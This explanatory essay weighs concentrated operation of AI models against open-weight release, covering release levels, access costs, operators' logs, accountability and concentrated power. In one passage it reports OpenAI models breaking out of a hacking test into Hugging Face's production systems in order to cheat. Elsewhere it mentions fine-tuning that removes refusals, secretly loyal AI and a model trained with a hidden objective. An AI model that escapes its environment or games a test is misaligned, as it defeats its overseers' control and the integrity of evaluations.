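# Concentrated Operation of AI Models and Accountability for Their Downstream Effects

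## Who runs a model, and how it can be released

The operation of AI models is concentrated when a few organisations handle most use of the most capable models, on computers they control. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their best models to themselves and sell access over the internet. Other developers, at present mostly Chinese ones, publish their models for anyone to download and run. A company that runs its own model may be able to notice harmful use, find the customer behind it and stop them. This is the main reason people give for keeping operation in the hands of a few organisations. Critics answer that those organisations gain too much power and that everybody else loses the benefits of openness.

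### Weights, hosting and fine-tuning

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, computers adjust billions of them, a little at a time, until the model predicts text well. Whatever the model has learned is stored in these weights, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model and alter it.

The usual way to alter a model is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on new examples. It usually takes far less data and computing than the original training. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write notes in its own format. Someone else might fine-tune it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Developers also train their own models further. For example, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the Beijing company's newest model as a further-trained version of its earlier Kimi K3.

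A hosted model is one that people can reach only through an operator's website, app or API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another). An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Many people call these models "open source". People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains that for AI models the phrase mostly means open weights. It means much more for ordinary software. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. Outsiders can run and change these models, but they can't rebuild them or check what data they were trained on.

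A developer can release a model's weights and keep hosting the model itself. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model became available through Moonshot's API on 23 October, before its weights were released. By 5 November, the weights were on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). After that, a request to K3.1 Pro could go to Moonshot's servers, another company's servers, or an office computer.

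### Following one request

Suppose someone asks a writing app for a convincing message that pretends to come from a bank. A small firm built the app on a hosted model. The firm is the deployer, and the company running the model is the operator.

Before any request is sent, the operator decides who may have an account. It can set a minimum age or block whole countries. But its customer here is the small firm, so it may know the firm's name and nothing about the person typing. When that person presses enter, the text goes to the firm's server and then to the operator's, and both companies can read it and keep a copy. The operator can then refuse the request at several points. It can cap the number of requests from one account, or run a filter that blocks the text before it reaches the model. The model's training may lead it to refuse, and a second filter can check the answer before it is sent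 back.

If the answer gets through, nobody in this chain sees what happens to it next, because any theft takes place in somebody's inbox and bank account. But the operator still has its records. It can review them days later, find a pattern, and close the account or tighten the filter for all its customers at once. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out that an API provider can block a user at any time. They also warn that thieves steal API keys, so the name on the account may belong to a victim, and that the monitoring that catches a fraudster also exposes sensitive material that honest customers type in. The chain sometimes includes another party, since companies other than the developers offered GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet through their own APIs.

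The same person could instead download an open-weight model. The site that hosts the file can ask for an account and agreement to a licence. This is usually the last check anyone else can impose, and it is weak because anyone who has the file can pass it on. Once the model is on the person's own computer, the request for the bank message stays there too. The model's trained refusals are still in the weights, but the person can remove them by fine-tuning, and there is no outside filter unless they install one. Nobody can revoke their access, since deleting the site's copy only stops new downloads from that site. The licence may forbid fraud, but the licensor would have to find out about the fraud before enforcing it.

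A developer that wants to limit what people do with open weights has to act before it publishes them. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights.

Many people use an open-weight model without downloading it, by sending requests to a company that runs it. Solaiman and colleagues call this managed hosting, and distinguish it from running the model on one's own hardware or on machines rented from a cloud provider. Arguments about "open" and "closed" models tend to skip this intermediate case. A managed host can read, filter and block much as Anthropic or OpenAI can, but it can't keep a determined user away from the model, since the user can switch to another host or download the weights.

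### The release gradient

Irene Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face, worked out the standard vocabulary for these choices. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, looked at systems that developers had made public between 2018 and 2022 and arranged the ways of releasing them along a line from closed to open. (The gradient has nothing to do with the gradients used in training.)

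| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's language model Gopher |
| Staged | Access that widens at intervals, with time in between to look for harm | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A page or app in which to type requests and get results | The image generator Midjourney |
| API | A connection for their own programs, sometimes with fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3, as first released |
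| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

The more open a release is, the more thoroughly outsiders can study and audit the system, and the harder it is for the developer to control what they do with it. Solaiman sees some merit in the API level as a compromise, because researchers can work with the model while the operator monitors activity. A developer can also restrict most of these levels to chosen people, which Solaiman calls gating and considers unreliable for downloads.

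Staged release fits awkwardly on the line because it describes a schedule, while the other levels describe what people can do. GPT-2 began as a staged release, and now anyone can download it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was a hosted model for less than two weeks before its weights came out, which counts as staging only if Moonshot used that time to look for harm. Developers don't always control the schedule. Stability AI first hosted its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days. Moving toward open release is also much easier than moving back, because a company can shut down an API but can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

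One trend in Solaiman's 2023 paper has not lasted. The paper found that language models with fewer than six billion weights tended to be open, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. In the first seven months of 2026, the largest open-weight model from a Chinese laboratory each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion weights, according to 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's summer survey.

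### Why release does not settle who can use a model

A model with 2.78 trillion weights is available to everyone, but rather few people can use it. *Beyond Release* examines this gap. People from more than one camp wrote the paper, including some from the Center for AI Safety, Hugging Face and EleutherAI. It separates availability (whether the developer has released a component) from access (whether a given person can do anything with it). Access has three parts: resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces, tools and the skill a person needs), and utility (whether the system does what that person wants, for instance in their own language).

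Running a large model takes many expensive chips because its weights normally have to fit in memory. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 405 gigabytes at one byte each. One of Nvidia's H100 chips holds 80 gigabytes. Allowing for working room, Solaiman and colleagues put the minimum at eight chips, which cost $200,000 at about $25,000 each, not including the servers. At the original two bytes per weight, and with the longest inputs the model accepts, the figure rises to twelve chips and $300,000. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, so at one byte each it would need 35 chips, costing about $875,000, for the weights alone. It uses only about 104 billion weights at each step, but the rest normally have to be in memory too. Storing the weights less precisely lowers the cost, and some small models run on a personal computer.

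Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with more than 100 billion weights account for 1% of all downloads to date, and those with under one billion account for 83%, 腾讯科技 reports. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one copy on a company's server can answer millions of requests. For the same reason, publishing the weights of a very large model need not lead many people or companies to run it. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most heavily used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers, had open weights. All of that use went through providers' servers, although OpenRouter's traffic doesn't measure how much other use happens on private machines.

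Access to hosted models can also create risks. A polished chat window lets people with no technical skill use a model, including those with bad intentions. Some operators offer fine-tuning through their APIs, and Solaiman and colleagues cite research in which such fine-tuning overrode a closed model's safeguards, sometimes without the customer intending it. Their paper presents a framework and applies it to four models as examples, but it doesn't measure whether cost or difficulty prevents harm. A bill of $300,000 would do little to deter a well-funded criminal group or a government.

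### Seeing, tracing, intervening and answering

People who say a company is "in control" of its model may mean any of four abilities, and a company can easily have some of these without the others.

Seeing a harm means finding out that it has happened. The victims of the bank message see it when their money is gone, and they don't need access to any model to do so. The operator has every request on file but may have seen only a slightly odd piece of writing.

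Tracking a harm involves both seeing it and tracing it, which means connecting it to a particular model, account or use. Solaiman warned in 2023 that the effects of a deployed system can be hard to trace back to that system. An ordinary scam message, for example, gives no reliable sign of which model wrote it. An operator's records help a great deal if investigators know which operator to ask. If the model was downloaded, they may have to find the computer it ran on.

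Intervening means stopping or limiting harm by refusing requests, closing accounts or withdrawing the model. An operator can intervene without tracing any harm. For example, it can tighten a filter for everyone after reading about a scam in the newspaper, or ban a customer whose requests never hurt anybody.

Holding a company accountable for a harm requires someone else, such as a court, a regulator or a large customer, who can demand an explanation, get the problem corrected and impose a penalty. A company with perfect records could still owe the victims nothing, while a legislature could make a developer pay for harm done with published weights whose use it can no longer see. Solaiman wrote that it was unclear who should answer when an AI system harms people, and noted that language technology researchers were split about evenly on whether developers are ethically responsible for misuse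 of what they release.

Running a model clearly helps its operator trace harm and intervene. It helps less with detecting harm, since much of it happens outside the operator's systems, and it does not by itself make the operator answerable to anyone.

### Who runs and who publishes the leading models in late 2026

The best models are hosted ones from three American companies. In mid-November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 59 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

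Chinese companies publish the leading open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest, followed by DeepSeek's models and Zhipu's GLM series. Alibaba's Qwen family has the most derived models, more than 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's autumn survey. American firms also publish large open-weight models, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling.

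How far open-weight models trail depends on the test. In late October, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 46 points, 12 behind the leader at the time. Under the previous version of the index, the gap had been 3. The new version relies mostly on questions or answers that developers can't see in advance, so the older tests may have overstated the abilities of open-weight models. The mix of tasks also changed, which could explain some of the difference. The lag looks short when measured in time, at two to five months in the Hugging Face survey and about four in Mozilla's report. If those estimates hold, anyone with enough hardware will be able to download something close to today's best hosted models by about May 2027.

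## The argument that a few operators can track harm better

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3, its most capable language model at the time, through an API without releasing the weights. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. Selling access would help pay for its research. Few people outside big companies could have used the weights anyway, because the models were so large and expensive to run. The company was also concerned about misuse. Because it couldn't predict what people would do with its models, it felt that widening access gradually was safer than releasing a model whose access nobody could adjust "if it turns out to have harmful applications".

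Only that last reason concerns harm, and OpenAI had an interest in calling the API safe because it earned money from it. But OpenAI did attach real controls. Before launching an application, customers had to pass a review in which OpenAI asked how open-ended the application was, how its makers would deal with misuse and who would use it. OpenAI worried most about applications that let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt. It suggested limiting the length and topics of requests, filtering the output, or having a person check it. It also promised to cut off customers who used the model for harassment, spam or astroturfing (faking a grassroots campaign).

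Toby Shevlane, a researcher on AI governance, turned this practice into a general proposal in *Structured access* (2022). Under his proposal, people use and study a model that stays under its developer's control. The developer restricts what they may do with it and prevents them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse engineering the model. His shorter *Sharing Powerful AI Models* connects the idea with the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time people can see a technology's effects, they can no longer reverse them. A developer that hosts its model can deploy it, observe its effects, and still withdraw it.

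### What an operator can do

The strongest version of the argument is that operators' logs of customer requests are easier to use when there are few operators. If three companies run nearly all the capable models, a fraud investigator with a suspicious text can ask all three whether their models produced it, which would be much less practical with three hundred hosts.

An operator also sees many customers at once. One request to translate a polite letter about an overdue payment is unremarkable, but two thousand such requests from forty accounts opened in the same week are a reason to investigate. The victims couldn't notice the pattern because each of them sees only one letter. OpenAI (2024) told a US government inquiry that it could not have disrupted state-linked hackers who were using its models if the hackers had been able to run those models on their own hardware.

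An operator that finds a problem can fix it for everyone who uses its model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, add that when only the developer runs a model, the model in use is the one the developer tested. People who download the weights can fine-tune them, merge them with other models or connect them to tools, and the original test results may not apply to what they make.

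The drawback of this control is that an operator's mistake can affect everyone. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) points out that every application built on a biased AI service inherits the bias. Providers also update their models regularly, and customers may be unable to recheck them.

The last advantage is that an operator is a company with a name, an address and money. A regulator can inspect it and a victim can try to sue it. Toh and Jain describe accountability for open weights as diffuse, since people repeatedly modify and re-upload a model until it is hard to say whose it is. However, their own scheme mainly holds users accountable. It divides AI systems into three tiers. Anyone could use the weakest systems anonymously, while users of the most powerful ones would have to identify themselves and leave a full record. This does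 more to make a fraudster answerable to the operator than to make the operator answerable to anyone, although Toh and Jain want public bodies, not the developers, to run the scheme.

Most of these advantages come from hosting a model, and only some from having few hosts. If a hundred companies each hosted their own unpublished model, all of them would have logs and an address, and all could withdraw their models. A regulator would find them harder to oversee, and no company could see what the others' customers were doing. So the case for having only a few operators, as opposed to the case against publishing weights, rests largely on detecting patterns that show up only in a large pool of requests.

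### The problem of many hands

Having fewer operators might also make it easier to say who is responsible. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) used the name "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of holding any one official morally responsible for a government's decisions when so many officials contribute to them in so many ways. Thompson thinks it distorts the idea of responsibility to blame whoever is at the top, or to blame everyone together, as people usually do. He would instead ask whether each person helped to cause the outcome, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

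Responsibility then depends largely on which excuses we accept. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects the excuse "If I don't do it, someone else will", because everyone involved could use it and then nobody would be responsible. A developer uses much the same excuse when it justifies publishing weights by saying that a similar model is already available. The release may add little danger in that case, but by Thompson's reasoning this doesn't settle who is responsible for harm that people do with the model. Ignorance is also a poor excuse if the person should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. If the same standard applies to companies, a developer can't escape responsibility merely because it no longer sees what people do with the weights it published.

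Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996. According to Cobbe and colleagues, she argued that no one person can account for a whole computer system, because groups and organisations usually produce these systems, often with components that others developed. Cobbe and colleagues think the difficulty has grown since then. A software company used to assemble its components into a finished product. Now several companies often keep control of their own components and pass data to one another while the product runs. Cobbe and colleagues call this an algorithmic supply chain. In one of their examples, a firm that sold copywriting software built on GPT-3 depended on OpenAI, which in turn depended on Microsoft's cloud.

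A company in such a chain can usually see the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones that those companies deal with. Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of this view the accountability horizon. The operator knows how the model works but little about the hospital or bank where somebody uses it. The hospital knows its patients but little about the model, so in many cases nobody knows enough about both to judge the risk. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that checking customers' identities and monitoring their requests extends the operator's view by only one or two steps. In its 2020 review, OpenAI tried to look further by asking customers about their own users. But Cobbe and colleagues reported in 2023 that AI service providers typically made few checks, if any, on who their customers were or what they intended.

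With language models, several companies in a chain can each write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's text. Deployers and users often don't know what instructions others have added, according to *Position is Power* (2025), so they may be unable to tell why a model behaves as it does. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says that companies probably also keep what they know about risks to themselves for commercial reasons, and that some risks arise only when one company's system interacts with another's. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that researchers have documented relatively little about which organisations depend on which.

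Concentrating operation reduces the number of operators in this chain, but the deployers, cloud companies and data suppliers remain. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal that discusses new legal scholarship, observes that most proposed rules for algorithms assume that some entity controls the system, and that Cobbe and colleagues upend this assumption. But their paper also finds that some companies matter far more than others. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. By that test, a dominant operator would bear more responsibility than a small one, because it knows and controls more.

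### One operator or ten

An operator that receives more requests can recognize a campaign of abuse that smaller operators might miss. Suppose someone sends 1,000 abusive requests as part of one campaign, every operator's filter catches 8% of those it receives, and an operator acts only once it has caught 50 that look alike. If all the requests go to one operator, it catches 80 and acts. If the sender spreads them evenly over ten operators, each catches 8 of the 100 it receives and does nothing.

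The ten operators have caught just as many requests as the single one. They only need to add them up.

| Arrangement (illustrative) | Catches that somebody can add up | Enough to act? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One operator | 80 | Yes |
| Ten operators, none sharing | 8 each | No |
| Ten operators, six sharing | 48 | No |
| Ten operators, seven sharing | 56 | Yes |
| Ten operators, all sharing | 80 | Yes |

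The single operator would reach 50 catches after about 625 requests, in time to stop the remaining 375. Ten operators that shared everything immediately would do equally well, but sharing is harder in practice. The operators have to recognise that their catches belong together, which may mean exchanging details about customers who have done nothing wrong. A single operator also has to link related catches, since the sender can open ten accounts under ten names, but it can compare those accounts without asking anybody's permission.

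The example also assumes that a small operator waits for as many catches as a large one. It could act sooner, but it would have more false alarms. Suppose the campaign lasts a week, and harmless customers also trip the filter, on average 20 times a week at the single operator and twice a week at each of the ten. If these accidents are independent, the single operator will practically never reach 50 because of them. A small operator that acts after 5 catches would almost certainly notice the campaign. But in a week without a campaign, each small operator would have about a 5% chance of reaching 5 by accident, and the chance that at least one of the ten did would be about 42%. A large pool therefore helps to separate weak signals from noise, and small operators can get that help by sharing what they catch.

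In 2023, AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House that included a forum for sharing information on risks, such as attempts to get around safeguards. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) notes that such a forum would have to restrict who can join and what they do with the information. Restricting membership could exclude the small hosts that need the forum most. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still described companies as learning about attacks and failures in isolation and sharing the lessons inconsistently, if at all. It ranked better sharing second in importance among its priorities and sixth in cost-effectiveness.

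Other industries have information sharing and analysis centres, through which competitors warn each other of attacks. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that the US Department of Homeland Security set one up for the leading AI developers, data centre operators and security agencies. The US government's AI Action Plan had already called for such a centre, but for critical infrastructure companies that use AI rather than companies that develop the most advanced models.

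Companies that host open-weight models could also join a sharing scheme, but a sender they caught could continue with a private copy of the model. The ten operators in the example can do the job of the single operator only because the sender cannot use a model anywhere else.

### From tracking to accountability

Suppose a dominant operator really does track harm better than anyone else. Whether anybody answers for the harm depends on what the operator does next. The following figures are also illustrative. The operator notices 90% of harms, traces 80% of those to their source, and acts on or discloses 20% of the ones it traces. The share of all harms that it acts on or discloses is

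0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.144.

Now suppose that several smaller operators notice only 40% of harms and trace 60% of those. Journalists, competitors and regulators put more pressure on them, so they act on or disclose 70% of what they trace:

0.4 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.168.

Out of 1,000 harms, the dominant operator traces 720 and the smaller operators trace 240. But the dominant operator acts on or discloses 144, while the smaller operators act on or disclose 168.

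The result is close, and it reverses if the dominant operator acts on or discloses 24% of the harms it traces instead of 20%. Better detection would help much less. Noticing every harm would raise the operator's total only to 160, while matching the smaller operators' rate of action or disclosure would raise it to 504, three times theirs. On these numbers, a dominant operator is the best arrangement if somebody compels it to be open and the worst if nobody does. Actual rates would be hard to measure, because only the operator knows how many harms it traced and kept quiet about. The calculation is also generous because it counts quietly closing an account as acting on a harm, which may protect the next victim but gives the last one no explanation or compensation.

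Operators have reasons to keep quiet about some harms. Disclosure can bring lawsuits, bad publicity and attention from regulators, and cutting off a customer costs money. These incentives probably differ by type of harm. An operator that catches a foreign hacker looks vigilant when it publishes the story, whereas an operator whose model gave dangerous medical advice looks negligent. If so, operators' public reports will contain more about misuse by customers than about faults in their own products.

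An operator also has some control over what evidence exists. *Accountability Capture* (2025) surveyed organisations that use algorithmic systems for purposes such as hiring and purchasing, and examined how they keep records for oversight. The organisation may decide which parts of a system to document and how to capture the data, in which case an outside investigator starts from records that the organisation designed.

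Contracts can widen the gap between control and accountability. According to Cobbe and colleagues, large providers reserve the right to change or cancel a service at will, while disclaiming legal accountability for the effects of its use. They can impose these terms because each customer needs the provider more than the provider needs any one customer. Courts may not always accept such terms, but they can only rule on them if someone brings a case. Raman, Shen and colleagues, in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025), warn that providers and deployers may blame each other for a harm while nobody fixes it. They want providers to disclose which deployers use their models and in what fields, possibly only to regulators or certification bodies if the information is commercially sensitive.

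Thompson's work on organisations helps to explain why the operator makes a poor overseer of itself. He would give specific people the job of watching for faults in how an organisation works, and blame them if they fail to. These overseers need to be both knowledgeable and independent, which is difficult because much of the useful knowledge comes from inside the organisation and from friends who work there. A dominant operator knows more than anyone about its model and is the least independent judge of it. Shevlane suggested that a neutral third party could decide which applications to permit, and that governments could require operators of widely used models to let outsiders study them. Both ideas would let the operator continue to see what its customers do while giving some of its decisions to others, but the outsiders would still depend on the operator for most of what they knew.

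### Harms that the logs don't show

Often the person harmed has never used the model. Raman and colleagues give the example of speech recognition in court. If the software makes more mistakes with one group's way of speaking, those mistakes can enter the official transcript and affect the outcome of the case. An operator might have both the audio and the text without noticing anything wrong, and it wouldn't have the judge's decision. An operator also can't tell from a lender's request to summarise an application whether the lender then turned the applicant down unfairly. The deployer is much closer to these events than the operator, but even the deployer may never hear from the people affected.

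Some harms don't come from any particular request. Raman and colleagues separate the effects of individual decisions from their cumulative effect on society, such as workers losing their jobs or moving into less secure ones. Nobody could trace a copywriter's lost job to one request in an operator's logs. Finding such effects requires employment figures, surveys and studies of whole industries. Interviewed by Hendrix (2023) in *Responsible Release and Accountability for Generative AI Systems*, Solaiman said that no one organisation, however large or well resourced, has all the perspectives and skills needed to assess a model fully.

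Concentration can cause a harm of this kind. Raman and colleagues warn that if many employers, schools and landlords rely on the same model, it can misjudge the same person in one application after another. When they use different models, someone underrated by one has a better chance with another. The dominant operator would hold all of those requests, but to notice the pattern it would have to recognise the same applicant across different customers and find out what each customer decided.

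## The objections from concentrated power and from openness

An employer or landlord who finds that the dominant model assesses people inaccurately needs a good alternative. Whether one exists depends on how many companies can afford to build the best models, and economists see reasons for that number to fall.

### Market power

Training a model costs a great deal, but answering each additional request costs very little. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. A company with a hundred million customers can recover that sum by earning $1.30 from each, while a newcomer has to spend it before it has any customers. The same model can also serve law firms, schools and programmers, so revenue from one market helps pay for entering the next.

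Korinek and Vipra also cite an estimate that spending on computing for the most advanced models has roughly tripled every year. If the market grows more slowly than that, it can support fewer and fewer companies. For example, if companies together earn $40 billion a year after running costs, and each must spend $4 billion a year to keep up with the best models, the market can support ten companies. If those earnings then double each year while the cost of keeping up triples, the market can support six companies after one year, four after two, two after three and one after four. If both triple, it can still support ten. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether the market or the cost will grow faster.

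Markets for digital platforms went through something similar in the early 2000s. Many companies competed at a loss for years, until only a few survived and could charge monopoly prices. Korinek and Vipra don't expect an exact repeat. People join a social network because their friends are on it, whereas one ChatGPT user gains little when another signs up. But an AI company can use its better model to help write the code for the next one, and so pull ahead in a way the platforms couldn't.

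A company can also use its position in one market to gain power in another. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while developing its own competing models. OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which put those companies' competitors at a disadvantage. An operator that did this regularly would help decide which companies succeed in banking or language teaching. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) adds that forecasts of higher productivity from AI assume broad access to powerful and affordable tools, which depends largely on whether new companies can enter the market and customers can switch providers cheaply.

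The best reply is that competition has been fierce so far. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 had a large lead. By November 2024, models from sixteen laboratories had surpassed the original GPT-4, and OpenAI had cut the cost of generating text by 92% in less than twenty months. Three companies still shared the top of Artificial Analysis's ranking in November 2026. However, several of the models that caught up with GPT-4 had open weights, and free models presumably helped keep prices down. The reply therefore depends partly on open-weight releases, which concentrated operation would rule out.

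Governments could also limit the market power of companies that host models, even if nobody publishes weights. Korinek and Vipra suggest common standards for APIs, so that customers can switch easily, and rules like those requiring electricity companies to offer similar customers the same terms. They think open release is very useful for competition but would stop being feasible if the models posed severe safety risks. Competition can also tempt developers to neglect safety. At that point, they write, governments may have to sacrifice some competition. That point is hard to recognise, especially when the companies that would gain from less competition know the most about the risks.

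### Political power

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could let a few people, or even one person, seize control of a state. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. If AI systems could do those jobs, a leader would no longer need anybody's consent. The argument concerns systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking. The models of April 2025 were far less capable than this.

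Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers. AI systems in the army or civil service could be openly loyal to one leader. They could be secretly loyal to someone, for instance an executive at the company that built them. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much more capable than anybody else's. Concentrated operation is most directly relevant to this third danger.

They estimate the possible size of such an advantage by dividing a company's computing power by that of a human brain. The largest AI company might have 10²³ operations per second available in 2030, and estimates for the brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing as efficiently as people do, the company could run between one million and ten billion copies of an expert. This range is so wide that the estimate establishes only that the number would be large.

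Access could also narrow inside the company. In 2025 employees could use versions of a model with few safeguards, and the public got a more restricted version some months later. Once AI can do AI research, the company may not need those employees, and a handful of executives could be left in charge of the AI workforce. A chief executive could then demand unrestricted use without the close monitoring that the company applies to its customers, perhaps on the grounds that monitoring slows down the work.

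A single national AI project would be worse than several competing companies. If several developers had similar ability, the army could use systems from two companies, and one company's systems could monitor the other's. If there were only one developer, perhaps nobody outside it would have the skill to tell whether its systems had a hidden loyalty. Davidson and colleagues expect the number of leading developers to fall, but they acknowledge evidence against this. In one dataset, the most expensive models from 2000 to 2020 came from four groups, while those since 2020 came from more than twenty. They make no claim about how many people would want to seize power this way.

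They don't recommend giving every capability to everybody. Who can use a dangerous capability affects two risks, roughly as follows.

| Who can use it | Risk of a coup | Risk from terrorists and hostile states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | Low, unless one person gets around the safeguards | Low |
| One person or small group | Highest | Low |
| Several trusted bodies that watch each other | Lower | Somewhat higher |
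| Everybody | Lowest | Highest |

Davidson and colleagues prefer the third arrangement for dangerous capabilities. Auditors, government safety institutes and more than one branch of government would have access, and several of them would monitor everyone's use. People who secure critical systems would get hacking capabilities before anyone else. Capabilities in strategy and political planning would be shared widely, because they do the most damage when only one side has them.

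Their proposals keep much of what hosting makes possible, including logs that people can later review for patterns of misuse. They would apply the same controls to executives and require several people to approve any use of a model without safeguards. Concentrated power is a serious objection to having one operator, or three that nobody inspects. It supports publishing weights less than one might expect, because a person with a huge data centre can run millions of copies of a published model while a newspaper or an opposition party runs a few.

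### Who decides what a model refuses

If three companies run most of the capable models, their policies determine what most people can get an AI to write, explain or investigate. Nobody elected these companies, and a user who thinks a refusal is wrong can usually do little except rephrase the request.

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's production systems in an attempt to cheat. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Hugging Face then tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial closed models, which refused on security grounds. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face instead used Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2, which reviewed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The rule behind the refusals was probably sensible, since malicious code looks the same whether an attacker or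 a victim sends it, but it kept Hugging Face from using the best tools when time mattered.

An operator can fix this problem by giving vetted investigators a version that refuses less. It can also publish its rules, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, so that users at least know what they are. Several operators with different rules would give people some choice. Open weights don't remove the developer's values either, because the developer trained them into the model and most users will never change them.

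Anyone who runs a copy of a model's weights outside the developer's control can change them, though. Techdirt (2026) makes this point about fears that the Chinese government influences Chinese models. Vetting helps less when every operator has decided to forbid a person's legitimate purpose. That person needs a model that nobody can take away, which is also what a fraudster wants.

### Scrutiny and adaptation

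Microsoft, Nvidia and other technology companies argue for outside scrutiny in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter to US policymakers. They point out that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They compare AI with open-source software, where many people read the code and find and fix its faults.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, accept that openness has usually been good for software but expect the comparison with software to fail for very capable models. Finding out why a model behaves dangerously takes a lot of time and money, and there may be no simple repair. If the developer produces an improved version, it can't make people replace the copies they have already downloaded, and anyone who wants to exploit a flaw has a good reason to keep the old version.

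The alternative is to let selected researchers and auditors examine a hosted model, though an ordinary API account may not be enough for them. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025), who gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team that could only send the model requests failed, while the teams that could also study its training data succeeded. Publishing the weights alone wouldn't have given outsiders that data. So an auditor inside a company could learn more than the public does from a typical open release, if the company or a government grants that much access.

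However, auditors wouldn't do all the work that people do with open weights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research. With open weights, a doctoral student can test an odd idea without first persuading a company that it is worth testing.

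Local adaptation is a more practical benefit. A hospital can fine-tune an open-weight model on its own treatment records without sending them to another company. It can also keep using the same version indefinitely, whereas an operator may change or withdraw a hosted model. Microsoft and the other signatories stress that businesses want to avoid depending on one supplier and to keep what they build. Fine-tuning a hosted model through an API is enough for some of them, but a hospital that does this has to trust the operator with its data and rely on the service continuing.

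### Privacy, dissidents and national independence

Someone who uses a hosted chatbot to plan a protest leaves the plan on a company's servers. The company can read it, a government can demand it, and a spy or a disloyal employee can steal it. Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, raises this problem in the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*. He notes that large AI companies comply with some government data requests to stay in business, and that their transparency reports describe this. Hosted models also generally require a credit card from a bank the company trusts, which excludes billions of people.

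Gladstein has spent two years helping activists use AI. He describes how they instructed AI agents to build online museums for political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, and ways to communicate when the internet is down. The activists could probably have built much of this with hosted models, but they would have had to reveal their work to an American company.

This objection conflicts directly with the argument from tracking, because the same records that an operator uses to catch fraudsters can be used against protesters. The operator can't know in advance whose records it will need. Deleting records sooner, encrypting them or resisting a government's demands would each reduce the danger, but people would still have to trust the operator, and deleting records quickly makes patterns of abuse harder to find.

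However, open weights protect privacy only if users can run the model themselves. Gladstein calls models on one's own device the "holy grail" and admits that they are at an early stage. The ones that fit on a phone aren't powerful enough for the personal agents activists need. The largest open-weight models need dozens of expensive chips, so most activists who want to use one have to send their requests to somebody else's server. They can choose a host in a country they trust, but that host can still read their requests.

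Publishing weights also helps the governments that activists oppose. Seger and colleagues list coercive surveillance of a population as a possible misuse of open models. But China can build its own models, so withholding weights would probably harm Chinese dissidents more than the Chinese government. Poorer authoritarian states may gain more from free models, which makes the overall effect on dissidents hard to judge.

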